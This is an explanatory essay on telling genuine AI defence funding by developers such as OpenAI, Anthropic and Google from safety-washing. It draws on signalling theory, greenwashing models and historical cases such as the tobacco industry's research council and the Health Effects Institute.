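# How to tell genuine AI defence funding from safety-washing

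## What is AI defence funding, and when does it count as safety-washing?

AI defence funding is money, shares, computing power or product access that an AI developer provides for work meant to reduce harm from AI. This work includes detecting pandemics, protecting hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted hackers, independently testing AI models, and researching how to keep them under human control. Universities, charities and specialist firms do some of it, and the developers' own staff do the rest. The spending attracts thanks but also suspicion, because the same developers build the systems that make the defences necessary.

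Critics call AI defence funding safety-washing when it gives the public a misleadingly favourable picture of how much a company does for safety. The charge is hard to settle, partly because "funding" can mean anything from a bank transfer to a free software licence, and partly because "safety-washing" combines two separate complaints.

### Who pays, and in what form

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives money both directly and through the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The foundation calls its funding of society's defences against AI risks "AI resilience", and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs that programme. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people.

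Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated mission alongside profit. Much of the money donated by people connected to the company comes from the personal wealth of its founders and staff.

Google, the maker of Gemini, is a much older and broader business and does much of its safety work in-house. It also counts among its contributions helping to set up the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together.

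Cash grants are the simplest form of AI defence funding. Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. But not every grant from such a funder counts. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in local services, the arts and journalism. These grants are unrestricted, so recipients may spend them as they choose. The terms are generous, but the grants are not AI defence funding because their main purpose is to help communities explore and use AI.

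Pledged shares are harder to value. Fortune (2026) reported that all seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth and that the company says it will match its employees' donations of shares. NDTV quoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the employees' pledges at "billions at current prices". Neither report ties these promises to AI defence, and the founders' money is their own, so only the part that ends up paying for defence work could count. The OpenAI Foundation also holds its wealth as a stake in a developer. Slashdot (2026), quoting The New York Times on a tax filing, put that wealth at $167 billion. Much of it exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out at an earlier valuation, so it can't pay for grants until the foundation sells shares or borrows against them. The share price also rises with the developer's commercial success, which gives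 the foundation, and arguably the groups that depend on its grants, an interest in that success.

In-kind support is help given as product access, credits (prepaid use of a company's AI) or computing power instead of cash. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion to help operators of critical American services defend themselves against hackers. The help consists of AI tools, training and technical aid, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Some announcements combine cash and in-kind support in a single figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* describes a four-year programme of grants, Claude credits and technical support. The programme is for health, education and economic mobility, so it isn't defence funding, but it illustrates the accounting problem, because nobody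 can tell from the headline sum how much a recipient could use to pay salaries. The developer also sets the price of its own credits, so a million dollars' worth at list price may cost it much less to supply. The recipient's staff also learn to use the developer's product.

Gifts of computing power raise the same question of price. A developer can lend researchers time on its own chips or pay their bill at a cloud provider. For an academic group that wants to study large models but can't afford to run them, this may be worth more than the same amount in cash. Lending chips costs the developer less if they would otherwise have been idle.

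Internal safety teams are the hardest form of defence funding to count. An engineer who stops a chatbot from leaking customers' data is doing safety work and product work at once, and an outsider who sees only a headcount can't separate the two.

### Pledge, commitment, disbursement

In January, Larkfield AI, an invented developer, announces $100 million over five years for defences against engineered pandemics. This is a pledge, meaning a public promise. In June its board approves $12 million for a university group that is building cheap air-cleaning units for hospitals. This is a commitment, meaning an approved award to a named recipient. In September Larkfield sends the group $3 million and withholds the other $9 million until there is a working prototype. The $3 million is a disbursement, meaning money paid. In December, journalists could report Larkfield's pandemic funding as $100 million,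 $12 million or $3 million, and each figure would have a real basis. Only the $3 million can have contributed to cleaner hospital air so far.

Companies use these terms loosely. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, refers to a "$25 billion commitment" to curing diseases and AI resilience. In the terms above, this is a pledge, and it covers medicine as well as defence. The amounts approved and paid can also differ widely. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. Grant-makers often pay in instalments, so a gap like this isn't suspicious in itself, but it becomes informative if it doesn't close.

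### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the older word, "greenwashing", in response to hotel notices that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. The hotels also saved money on laundry, and Westerveld concluded that their real objective was often profit.

Scholl (2022) proposed the AI version in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI. Scholl's leading example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. (Scholl traced the story to a book that seemed hostile to Chevron and acknowledged that it might be misleading.) Scholl predicted that as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, attracted more money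 and attention, more people would dress up their projects as contributions to it. Scholl thought this had already begun, and pointed to a start-up that planned to train AI to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence", but acknowledged knowing the company only from its website.

One reader replied that people in AI ethics had already been using the term in 2018. Another reply proposed a questionnaire requiring researchers who claim that a paper reduces catastrophic risk from AI to explain how it does so. Sceptics answered that authors would fill it in just before the deadline and could link nearly any paper to safety in some roundabout way. The response was that a bad written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack, whereas a vague spoken claim changes with the audience. Both sides seem right, and the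 same points apply to funding. A company can game any disclosure form, but someone can check a specific claim such as "we paid this laboratory $3 million in September" in a way that mostly isn't possible with "we are investing in resilience".

By 2023, forum writers were applying the term "safety-washing" to whole companies. They described firms that might choose whichever idea of safety suited them, or set up a safety team, promote it to journalists and give it little power. They said this was harmful because a company that wins public approval with the safety label has less reason to do the safety work.

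Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) brought the term into the research literature in *Safetywashing* and gave it a technical meaning. They examined whether benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) that are presented as safety tests measure anything apart from general ability, and found that many largely don't. Larger, more capable models tend to score better on these benchmarks anyway, so a developer can report progress on safety when it has only trained a stronger model.

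*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is the most systematic study of what companies say about safety, though it doesn't use the term "safety-washing". It analyses 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three companies chosen by the market share of their chatbots. The researchers searched each company's website for seven terms (harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation, responsibility), took the top 25 results and screened them for relevance, finishing the collection in July 2025. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language builds up authority and makes some arrangements look natural. Two of the researchers together developed a set of labels on samples of the documents, and one of them then applied the labels to the full set.

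De and colleagues found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but leave unclear who is accountable for harm after it happens. The companies welcome regulation, but with conditions. Anthropic wanted rules to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google advised governments to leave general liability law alone until thorough research had shown that existing law fails. All three companies present safety as a process that never finishes, which is a fair description of the engineering but also gives them an excuse when something goes wrong. They also compare their work to practices in industries that people already trust to some degree. Anthropic, for example, compares AI testing to flight tests and radiation monitoring. De and colleagues conclude that this language presents the companies as diligent stewards and leaves less room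 for outside oversight.

The study is weak evidence of safety-washing. The researchers read what companies publish but did not check it against what companies do, and they say that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise. A sincere company would also write many of the same sentences, because safety research really is unfinished and governments really do have a part in it. Google concedes that leaving the most transformative uses of AI to companies alone would be undemocratic, and the paper interprets even this as a way of shoring up Google's authority over everything else. It's hard to see what a company could have written that this method would have counted in its favour. The distinction between responsibility and accountability is still useful for judging funding, because a pledge is a statement about future responsibility and need not specify who is accountable if the money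 never comes.

### Motive and substance

Westerveld criticised the hotels' motive, saying they wanted to save on laundry. Ren and colleagues object that the test doesn't measure what it is labelled as measuring, whatever its designers intended. "Safety-washing" covers both kinds of complaint, and people who argue about it often answer a complaint about why a company pays with evidence about whether its claims match what it does, or the reverse.

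The motive behind a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A researcher who cares a great deal about safety may still present a benchmark as a measure of safety when it tracks raw capability. A company that wants only good press may promise $10 million for vaccine stockpiles and pay it all on time, and that money can still fund useful work. Scholl guessed that the towel notices do the environment a little good on balance.

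Claims are easier to check than motives, at least when they are specific, because payments and published results can be traced. A working test of motive is whether the company would fund much the same work if it gained no reputation or political advantage from it. If it would, it is a sincere funder. The work need only be "much the same" because few companies are indifferent to praise. A firm that gives $100 million but would have given $90 million without the praise is sincere enough for most purposes.

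The test is about reputation and politics, so a company can pass it without being selfless. The hotels might well pass, since the laundry savings alone could justify the notices. A developer that gives away security software to win customers later might pass too. Passing doesn't settle whether the work has substance, because a company that would fund the work anyway may still mislead the public about what it is for or how much it amounts to.

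Outsiders can't apply the test directly, because it depends on what a company would do if no one were watching. The company's own statements help little, because sincere and insincere funders would describe themselves in the same way. Internal documents would help more, but outsiders seldom see them while the question is still open. Even insiders may not know whether the funding passes the test. One participant in the forum debates described safety-washing as what happens when people try to do safety research at an AI company and their mistakes keep favouring their employer. In a large company, the scientist who proposed a grant may also have had quite different reasons from the executive who approved it in the week of a Senate hearing.

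That leaves indirect evidence, meaning visible facts that would tend to look different if the company were insincere, ideally because they are costly to fake. Five are open to outsiders, at least in part:

- How large is the funding beside the company's capability spending, which is what it spends on making its AI systems more powerful and running them?
- How much of each pledge has become a commitment, and how much has the company disbursed?
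- Do announcements cluster around regulatory threats, such as a pending law, investigation, lawsuit or official approval that could restrict the company?
- Can recipients criticise the company in public and keep their funding?
- Does the work examine the funder's own products, or only dangers that come from elsewhere?

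## What makes a signal of sincerity hard to fake?

A signal of sincerity is hard to fake when sending it would cost an insincere company more than it would gain by looking sincere. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) worked out the theory for employers, who have much the same problem as outsiders judging an AI developer. An employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, and would learn little by asking because they would all give the same answer. The employer therefore has to rely on visible traits. Applicants can't choose some of these, such as age, but they can acquire others at a cost, the main example being education. Spence used the word "signal" only for traits that applicants can acquire.

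### The separation condition

In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone better at the job. Each unit of it costs less productive workers 1, counting money, time and effort, and costs more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y\* raises a worker's pay by 1. Reaching it costs a less productive worker y\*, which is more than the raise if y\* is above 1, and costs a more productive worker y\*/2, which is less than the raise if y\* is below 2. If y\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get that much education, which confirms the employer's initial belief that educated workers are more productive.

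Spence also described a market in which education doesn't separate more productive workers from less productive ones. Suppose half the workers are of each kind. The employer assumes that anyone without the qualification is less productive, and treats people who have it as a random draw, worth 1.5 on average. If y\* is below 0.5, everybody gets the qualification, because anyone without it would lose more in pay than they saved, and so the employer learns nothing from it. AI developers' published safety principles may have become this kind of signal, since a developer with none would stand out.

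A signal of sincerity is hard to fake if it costs a sincere party less than the gain from looking sincere, but costs an insincere party more than that gain. Suppose Larkfield AI is a sincere funder of AI defence, while its rival Dunmore AI, also invented, wants only the reputation. Looking sincere is worth $500 million to each company, through lighter regulation, easier hiring and more trusting customers.

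Each firm comes out $400 million ahead by giving a university $100 million, so both give, and outsiders can't tell the firms apart by the grant. Critics then ask to inspect both companies and publish what they find. This would cost Larkfield $100 million in staff time and minor embarrassments. It would cost Dunmore $800 million, because the critics would find shelved test results and a safety team that nobody listens to, and customers and legislators would react. Larkfield agrees because it still gains $400 million, while Dunmore refuses because it would lose $300 million.

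The example assumes that a firm with insincere motives also has more to hide. That is plausible but not always true, since a firm can have a good or bad record whatever its motives. Spence made a similar point about education, which may signal ability for some jobs and not for others. Inspection gives direct evidence of how a company behaves, but it is evidence of the company's motives only to the extent that motives and behaviour are correlated.

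A large enough grant can also separate the firms. Larkfield wants the research done, so it gets more than praise for its money. (Spence likewise treated enjoyment of studying as reducing the cost of education.) If Larkfield values the research at its full price, a $600 million grant costs it nothing on balance, whereas Dunmore would be paying $600 million for a reputation worth $500 million. With a $100 million grant, Larkfield still gets more from the research than Dunmore does, but Dunmore can profit by imitating it. The grant's real cost to the firm also matters. Dunmore would still imitate Larkfield if it could give "$600 million" in product credits that cost it $150 million to supply.

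The gain from looking sincere can change, as well as the cost. If a pending bill threatened Dunmore's main product, looking sincere might be worth $900 million to the company, and it would then let the critics in despite the risk of what they might find. So the same act is weaker evidence when a company has more to gain from looking sincere.

### Expensive signals and honest ones

A signal stays honest if sending it would leave cheats worse off. The burden on honest senders has no effect on this, and they may lose nothing or even profit from the signal. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) showed this mathematically. Signalling theory is therefore wrongly summarised as the claim that only signals that burden the sender are honest. The handicap principle in biology, according to which a peacock's tail is a reliable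 sign of health because it is such a burden, is a version of that claim and is also wrong as a general rule.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the idea on 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly assigned each player high or low quality. Each then sent a weak or a strong signal to another player, who decided whether to give the sender a resource worth 1,200 forints. In some rounds the strong signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weak one, but high-quality senders only 200 more. In others the extra cost was the same for everyone. The researchers separately varied whether high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, got it free or were paid to send it. The difference in extra cost affected honesty far more than what high-quality senders paid, and honesty was very high even when those senders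 made money from the signal.

An AI company's safety measure can be evidence of sincerity even if it was good for business, though critics sometimes dismiss such measures for that reason. A developer that publishes an audit it is proud of may lose nothing by it, but the audit is still informative if a worse developer would not have dared to publish its own. Conversely, spending a huge sum is not in itself evidence of sincerity if an insincere rival would happily have paid it too.

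Words are usually the easiest signals to send. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that explicit ethical commitments can't signal ethical intent on their own, because nothing in the words ensures that ethical behaviour reliably accompanies them. Rosenstock also warns against treating every misleading signal as deliberate deception, since any visible act can carry information, even if nobody in the company thought of it as a message.

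A promise is more credible if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four ways this can happen. Its analysis is mainly about governments but includes one case study on companies that build language models. A public promise ties the sender's hands, because going back on it is embarrassing. Sunk costs are incurred from the start, as when a company has already paid for a testing facility. Instalment costs continue over time, as when a company keeps letting outsiders verify a system. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can earn the money back. A pledge of AI defence funding ties the funder's hands only if somebody will notice a breach. Money already disbursed is a sunk cost, while free credits that later turn recipients into customers look like a reducible one.

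Spence's model fits AI developers badly in one respect. In the model, employers eventually learn how good their workers are and correct their beliefs, but the public may never learn why a company gave money, so a mistaken belief about what a signal means can last a long time. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Large AI developers make announcements often, so their record of keeping earlier promises provides a little evidence.

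### Weighing imperfect signals

Real signals don't separate companies as cleanly as the inspection separated Larkfield from Dunmore. Some sincere firms refuse inspections because their lawyers are nervous, and some insincere ones accept because they underestimate what the inspectors will find. An imperfect signal is still useful if sincere funders show it more often than insincere ones, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more often.

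Suppose that 60% of sincere funders and 30% of insincere ones let recipients publish without approval. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. To use it, multiply the odds:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

An observer who thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere starts with odds of 1 to 1, and seeing the signal raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of two in three. A more sceptical observer who starts at one in five (odds of 1 to 4) ends at one in three. The signal doubles the odds for both, but they still reasonably disagree because they started with different odds. Not seeing the signal is also evidence. This happens with 40% of sincere funders and 70% of insincere ones, so it multiplies the odds of sincerity by 40/70, and an observer who started at even odds drops to a probability of a little over one in three.

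The strength of a signal depends on how much more common it is among sincere funders than insincere ones. If 95% of sincere funders publish safety principles and 90% of insincere funders do too, the ratio is about 1.06, and the principles are almost no evidence of sincerity. A signal that appears in only 20% of sincere funders but in 2% of insincere ones has a ratio of 10, which moves even odds of sincerity to about 91%. Its absence is only weak evidence of insincerity, since most sincere funders lack it too.

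All of these percentages are invented. Nobody has a sample of AI developers whose motives are known, so any ratio for a real company is a judgement. It is still better to argue about whether a ratio is nearer 1 or 5 than about whether a company is really good, because to estimate the ratio both sides have to say how an insincere company would have behaved.

### Ranking the five signals

The costs are unmeasured too, so this ranking rests on reasoning about who would lose what.

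Funding work that examines the firm's own products should be the hardest signal to fake, provided that the examiners can publish. An insincere firm would be paying for research that could harm it, and it can't limit that harm in advance. Funding a laboratory that studies natural pandemics doesn't carry this risk, however valuable the laboratory is.

Recipients' freedom to criticise their funder comes next, for a similar reason. A firm with more to criticise has more to fear from critics. I expect the gap between firms to be smaller here, though, because many recipients have no inside access. A group that makes air filters, for example, may be entirely free to criticise its funder but have nothing to reveal.

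Delivering the pledged money ranks third. A company collects much of the praise on the day it announces a pledge, so an insincere firm that later pays gets little extra credit for its money, while a sincere firm gets work it wants. This difference shrinks if journalists track every payment, because the insincere firm then also has a reputational reason to pay. Tracking therefore makes payment more likely but less informative about motive.

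The size of the funding relative to capability spending comes fourth. A grant costs a sincere firm and an insincere one the same amount, so its size distinguishes them only when it exceeds what looking sincere is worth, as the $600 million grant did. Outsiders don't know that threshold, which could be billions of dollars for a very large developer.

The timing of an announcement is the weakest signal of sincerity. A company can easily delay announcing a grant by a month to avoid the week of a hearing, and a sincere company may choose that week because reporters are paying attention. Funding that began years before anyone threatened to regulate is better evidence, since it offered little political protection at the time.

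### Greenwashing as selective disclosure

A company can also mislead without faking anything, by reporting its real successes and leaving out the rest, which is how *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwashing. One of the paper's examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when it had installed the systems on 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed under Alaska's strict rules. Another is a US government programme that let electricity companies report greenhouse gas cuts project by project. Between 1995 and 2003, the participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose.

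In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm has two activities. Each succeeds with probability r and otherwise fails. A success is worth u to the firm, and a failure is worth the smaller amount d. For each activity, the manager has probability θ of learning the result, and can publish or withhold it but can't lie about it. Investors know r and θ and value the firm accordingly. If the firm reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. With probability α the activist gets proof of a hidden failure and imposes a penalty P, for instance by organising a boycott.

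The interesting case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure. The manager can report both, report only the success (which is greenwashing), or say nothing. The choice depends on the expected penalty compared with the most that greenwashing could gain:

η = αP / (u − d)

If a success is worth $100 million more than a failure, and the activist has a 20% chance of imposing a $200 million penalty, η is 0.4 (the expected penalty of $40 million divided by $100 million). The firm always greenwashes when η is 0 and never does when η is 1 or more. In this example, η would reach 1 if the chance of the penalty rose to 50%.

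In between, with η below one half, behaviour depends on what investors already expect. A firm with a poor reputation (low r) reports everything, because the success is welcome news and the failure surprises nobody. A firm with an excellent reputation says nothing, because the success adds little and the failure would hurt. Firms in the middle greenwash, since they have something to gain from the good news and something to lose from the bad. (Near the boundaries between these groups, firms randomise.)

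Raising the penalty always reduces greenwashing, but it doesn't always produce more information. Firms that expect bad results and know their own record well become more open, while firms that expect good results but know their record less well may "clam up". Lyon and Maxwell found a partial remedy in environmental management systems, a firm's internal procedures for measuring its own impact. A firm known to have such a system can't plausibly claim ignorance, so its silence looks like concealment. Firms in the model gain nothing by adopting one voluntarily, and Lyon and Maxwell suggest that governments may have to push them. The emphasis on scrutiny has some empirical support. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* covered 4,750 public companies in 45 countries, and a summary of the research, Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), names outside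 scrutiny and norms of transparency as key factors in whether companies disclose selectively.

For AI defence funding, the grant is the success that the company reports, and the withheld result might be a failed internal safety test. An observer who checked that the grant exists would then learn nothing about the omission. The model also gives reason to be cautious about interpreting silence, because a developer that publishes little about its safety work may be hiding failures, or may have a good record and fear that activists will punish any boast. The model covers only what firms report, not how they decide what to fund. Its activist also follows a fixed rule, whereas real campaigners choose their targets.

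### Mixed motives

One objection is that companies aren't simply sincere or insincere. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) treats good deeds as the product of three motives: caring about the cause, wanting a material reward and wanting a good name. Observers see the deed and have to guess the mix. Rewards make the guess harder, because people wonder whether the deed was done for the reward. Publicity can have the same effect when some people care much more about their image than others do. The paper is about individuals, and a company with thousands of staff presumably has an even more complicated mix of motives.

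The objection is right about companies, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to. A sincere funder can still enjoy the praise, and signalling can work even when a funder's motives are mixed. In *Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing* (Wu, Zhang and Xie, 2020), the responsible firm wants profit as well as social good, and its rival wants only profit. When the public can see little of what firms do, the profit-seeking firm imitates the responsible one by spending on the visible part, but it stops imitating when the public can see enough.

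Sincere firms may also overspend for show. *Greenwashing Under Competition* models firms that can also advertise their good works. When advertising has a moderate influence on consumers, a responsible firm in the model spends more than it otherwise would to make imitation too expensive, but a profit-seeking firm imitates it anyway when the influence is strong. A sincere company may therefore do some of its spending only for its reputation, so it is useful to ask how much it would spend without that motive. Bénabou and Tirole's point about rewards still applies in practice, so a grant that brings the company customers and arrives during an investigation deserves a likelihood ratio close to 1.

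### Signals that become targets

Once companies know which signals observers trust, they will try to produce them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this problem, a form of Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure). The more heavily a decision depends on some data, the more people manipulate the data and the less informative the data become. The paper recommends that the decision-maker commit in advance to giving the data less weight than they seem to deserve. For example, an observer might treat a likelihood ratio of 2 as 1.5, which moves even odds to 60% instead of 67%.

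But publicity doesn't ruin every signal. In Spence's market everyone knows the education requirement, and the less productive workers still don't meet it because it isn't worth it to them. Dunmore could read this argument and would still lose $300 million by admitting the critics. The objection is strongest against signals that are easy to imitate, such as a well-chosen announcement date or an "independent" review by a friendly firm, so an observer should discount those most.

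### Is safety research a poor way to buy goodwill?

In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, one commenter argued that safety-washing isn't a big worry for researchers who study extinction risks from AI. Their work seems strange to most of the public, so a company could buy far more goodwill per dollar elsewhere. A funder can easily find causes with wider appeal, such as the local services and arts that the OpenAI Foundation supports. If the commenter is right, paying for extinction-risk research is evidence of sincerity, much as the $600 million grant was.

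Another commenter replied that the audience is small but influential, and includes talented machine-learning researchers whom the developers want to hire. A firm competing for those people could fund safety research as a recruiting expense. The reply seems right to me, and the original argument will also weaken as more voters and legislators worry about AI.

Safety research can also earn back its cost by improving products. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, another forum post, points out that techniques for inspecting models and making them do what people intend also help companies turn them into commercial systems. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post about whether to take jobs at the leading developers, goes further, claiming that these companies strongly select against research that doesn't help them build superintelligence. That is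 a sweeping claim about motives, but the commercial point doesn't depend on it. Spence noted that if education is productive enough compared with its cost, everyone invests heavily and it may stop working as a signal. By the same logic, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions better is a poor test of sincerity, because Dunmore would pay for it too. Research that could delay a profitable release is a better test, especially if the company funds it without using it to recruit.

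## Would these signals have exposed insincere funding in other industries?

The ranking of the five signals rests so far on invented companies. Some older industries allow a rougher test on real companies, because lawsuits, released documents or decades of published results have since shown how genuine their funding was. The test scores each case on what outsiders could see at the time, then compares the score with what came out later. The worst case is the American cigarette makers' research council. Its signals would have been mixed, and two would have made it look better than it was.

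In other industries, capability spending means what the company spends on its main business, and freedom to criticise mostly means freedom to publish results that the funder dislikes. A score is "good" if the facts visible at the time should have made an observer think sincerity more likely, and "bad" if they should have made it seem less likely.

### The cigarette makers' research council

In December 1953 the major American cigarette companies met to plan a joint response to the growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The next month they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. In it they promised to pay for research into tobacco and health, and to take advice from scientists outside the industry. They distributed the money through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they reorganised in 1964 as the Council for Tobacco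 Research.

The timing looked suspicious from the start. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that a leading medical journal had confirmed the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1950. The companies announced their joint research effort only once that evidence had begun to threaten them. The threat came more from frightened customers than from any pending law, but an observer still had good reason to suspect a public relations exercise. The size of the effort was harder to judge, because the advertisement named no sum to compare with what the companies spent on selling cigarettes.

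Delivery looked good for decades. The Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper at the University of Minnesota, reported in 1998 that the university alone had done millions of dollars' worth of studies for the council since 1956. The council kept paying for research until 1999, 45 years after the advertisement.

The council also appeared to give its grant recipients freedom. Harmon McAllister, its last scientific director, said in written testimony for the companies' defence in a federal lawsuit (*Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*) that a board of scientists rated the applications and the scientific director decided on the board's advice. The defence also pointed to publications by the council's researchers that showed links between smoking and disease.

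The announcement deserved a good score on whether the council would examine its funders' own product, because the companies had promised research on tobacco and health. But *Influencing Science Case Studies*, from Tobacco Tactics, a website that tracks the industry, describes a committee that looked for other causes of cancer instead of studying smoking. The committee published annual reports, so a patient reader could have noticed how much of the money went to questions that were unlikely to implicate cigarettes.

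In private, the tobacco companies' public relations adviser, John Hill, had persuaded the chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it, because research could sow doubt. In the federal judgment against the industry, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Kessler (2006) found that in the 1950s the companies began a joint campaign to deny the link between smoking and disease, even though they recognised it in their own documents.

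The judgment also covers the council's "special projects", a second stream of research money. Critics told the Minnesota Daily that the council really had an independent board for basic science and an informal one, controlled by industry lawyers, for special projects. Their evidence included memos from a set of 22,000 documents that the companies had kept secret as communications with their lawyers. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler as writing that the lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake".

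A biochemist with an ordinary council grant could therefore have said truthfully that nobody interfered, and the public would still have got the wrong impression of the council. The respectable grants made all of it look respectable, including the part the lawyers ran.

An appeals court upheld the companies' liability in 2009 but excluded the council because it had disbanded, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. The industry's 1998 legal settlement had required the council to dissolve, and Kessler's ruling barred the companies from rebuilding it under another name, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts.

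### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International promised $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose stated goal was to eliminate smoking worldwide. *Heated tobacco products*, a critical account of the industry's newer products, describes the foundation as an apparent attempt to repair the company's reputation and expand the market for devices that heat tobacco instead of burning it.

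The total of $960 million came to $80 million a year, a small expense for a company with annual sales in the tens of billions. The timing looked bad because the company was bringing its heated products into many markets and needed governments to treat them more leniently than cigarettes. The company wanted to promote these products and stood to gain if research made them look safer than cigarettes, so the foundation's funding of such research may not satisfy the last of the five signals.

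The best evidence available to outsiders was in the governing documents. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, an analysis of news coverage of the foundation, reports that the money depended on the foundation working towards its stated goals, which matched the company's agenda. The foundation's president appointed the board members, who each received $50,000 a year. A researcher who wanted to argue that heated tobacco was a distraction from quitting could guess that the foundation would not welcome the argument.

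Health organisations rejected the foundation without waiting for its results. The World Health Organization refused to work with it in 2017 and again in 2019, when the WHO's director-general urged governments to do the same, according to *Public health round-up*. In January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health also refused, on the grounds that their schools already rejected tobacco money. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes the boycott entirely to the foundation's funding and its position as a proxy for the industry, not to anything it advocated.

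The deans' refusal owed much to the funder's history, so the case is a poor test of the five signals. They might have refused even if the company had given the money with no conditions. Most AI developers have a much shorter record for outsiders to consult.

Later evidence mostly supports the sceptics, but it is much weaker than the tobacco papers. In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) collected information on the foundation from 2017 to 2021 and compared its behaviour with a list of strategies that companies have used to influence science. They found marked similarities, including research friendly to the industry. Collecting the material as events unfolded protected them somewhat from hindsight. But they were looking for the strategies on the list, and a document analysis can't establish what executives intended.

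The foundation's money also became hard to trace once it passed through other organisations. *Correction* (2021), a notice in the medical journal BJGP Open, corrects an article about smoking during the pandemic. The article's author, a paid director of a research centre, had declared that neither the author nor the centre had received tobacco industry funding. The corrected version disclosed that the centre had received grants from the foundation, though the author had no specific funding for the article.

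Philip Morris International cut its annual payment in 2020 and ended the agreement in 2023 with a final grant, leaving its total payments well short of the original pledge. An observer who scored delivery in 2018 would have had almost no evidence to use, since a 12-year pledge can appear on track for years before it fails. The company may have lost interest when the foundation failed to win over health organisations, but the shortfall could also reflect an ordinary change of budget.

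A company that sells heated tobacco has a commercial reason to pay for research that helps move smokers onto it, so it might have funded some of this work even if doing so did nothing for its reputation. It would then count as a sincere funder of that research, but the research could still be slanted.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit that studies how air pollution affects people, is the counterexample. Its core funding comes from the motor industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates that industry. The institute grew out of talks in 1978 and 1979 between the head of the EPA and the carmakers' chief executives, who wanted science that both sides could trust.

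The EPA and the carmakers usually contribute about equally to the Health Effects Institute. The EPA's share for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If the carmakers withdrew over a result they disliked, the institute would lose a large part of its income but could continue for a while on public money. The carmakers' money also gives the institute some protection against pressure from the EPA, which may welcome evidence that justifies its rules.

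The rules then keep both sponsors away from the research, according to slides from the Health Effects Institute. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of directors, so neither can fill it with allies. The board appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors. A research committee picks studies through open competition, and a separate review committee, which has no part in choosing or supervising the studies, examines every result. The institute publishes all results, positive or negative, with the reviewers' commentary.

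Outsiders could judge the institute's progress fairly early. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the US Congress's audit office, counted 24 manufacturers among the funders and 49 research projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million. The institute had completed only four. Officials from both the agency and the industry considered its work credible and objective. Both groups were judging a body they funded, but their agreement carries a little more weight because one regulates the other.

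The institute would have scored badly on two of the five signals, size and timing. The agency got $2 of research for each federal dollar, so the industry's half of the $15 million comes to roughly $300,000 per manufacturer over several years. The carmakers also joined while facing regulation of exhaust fumes. Delivery looked promising but was at an early stage. Freedom to publish looked good, and so did the subject matter, because the institute's charter, as the EPA describes it, covers the health effects of emissions from the funders' own product, motor vehicles.

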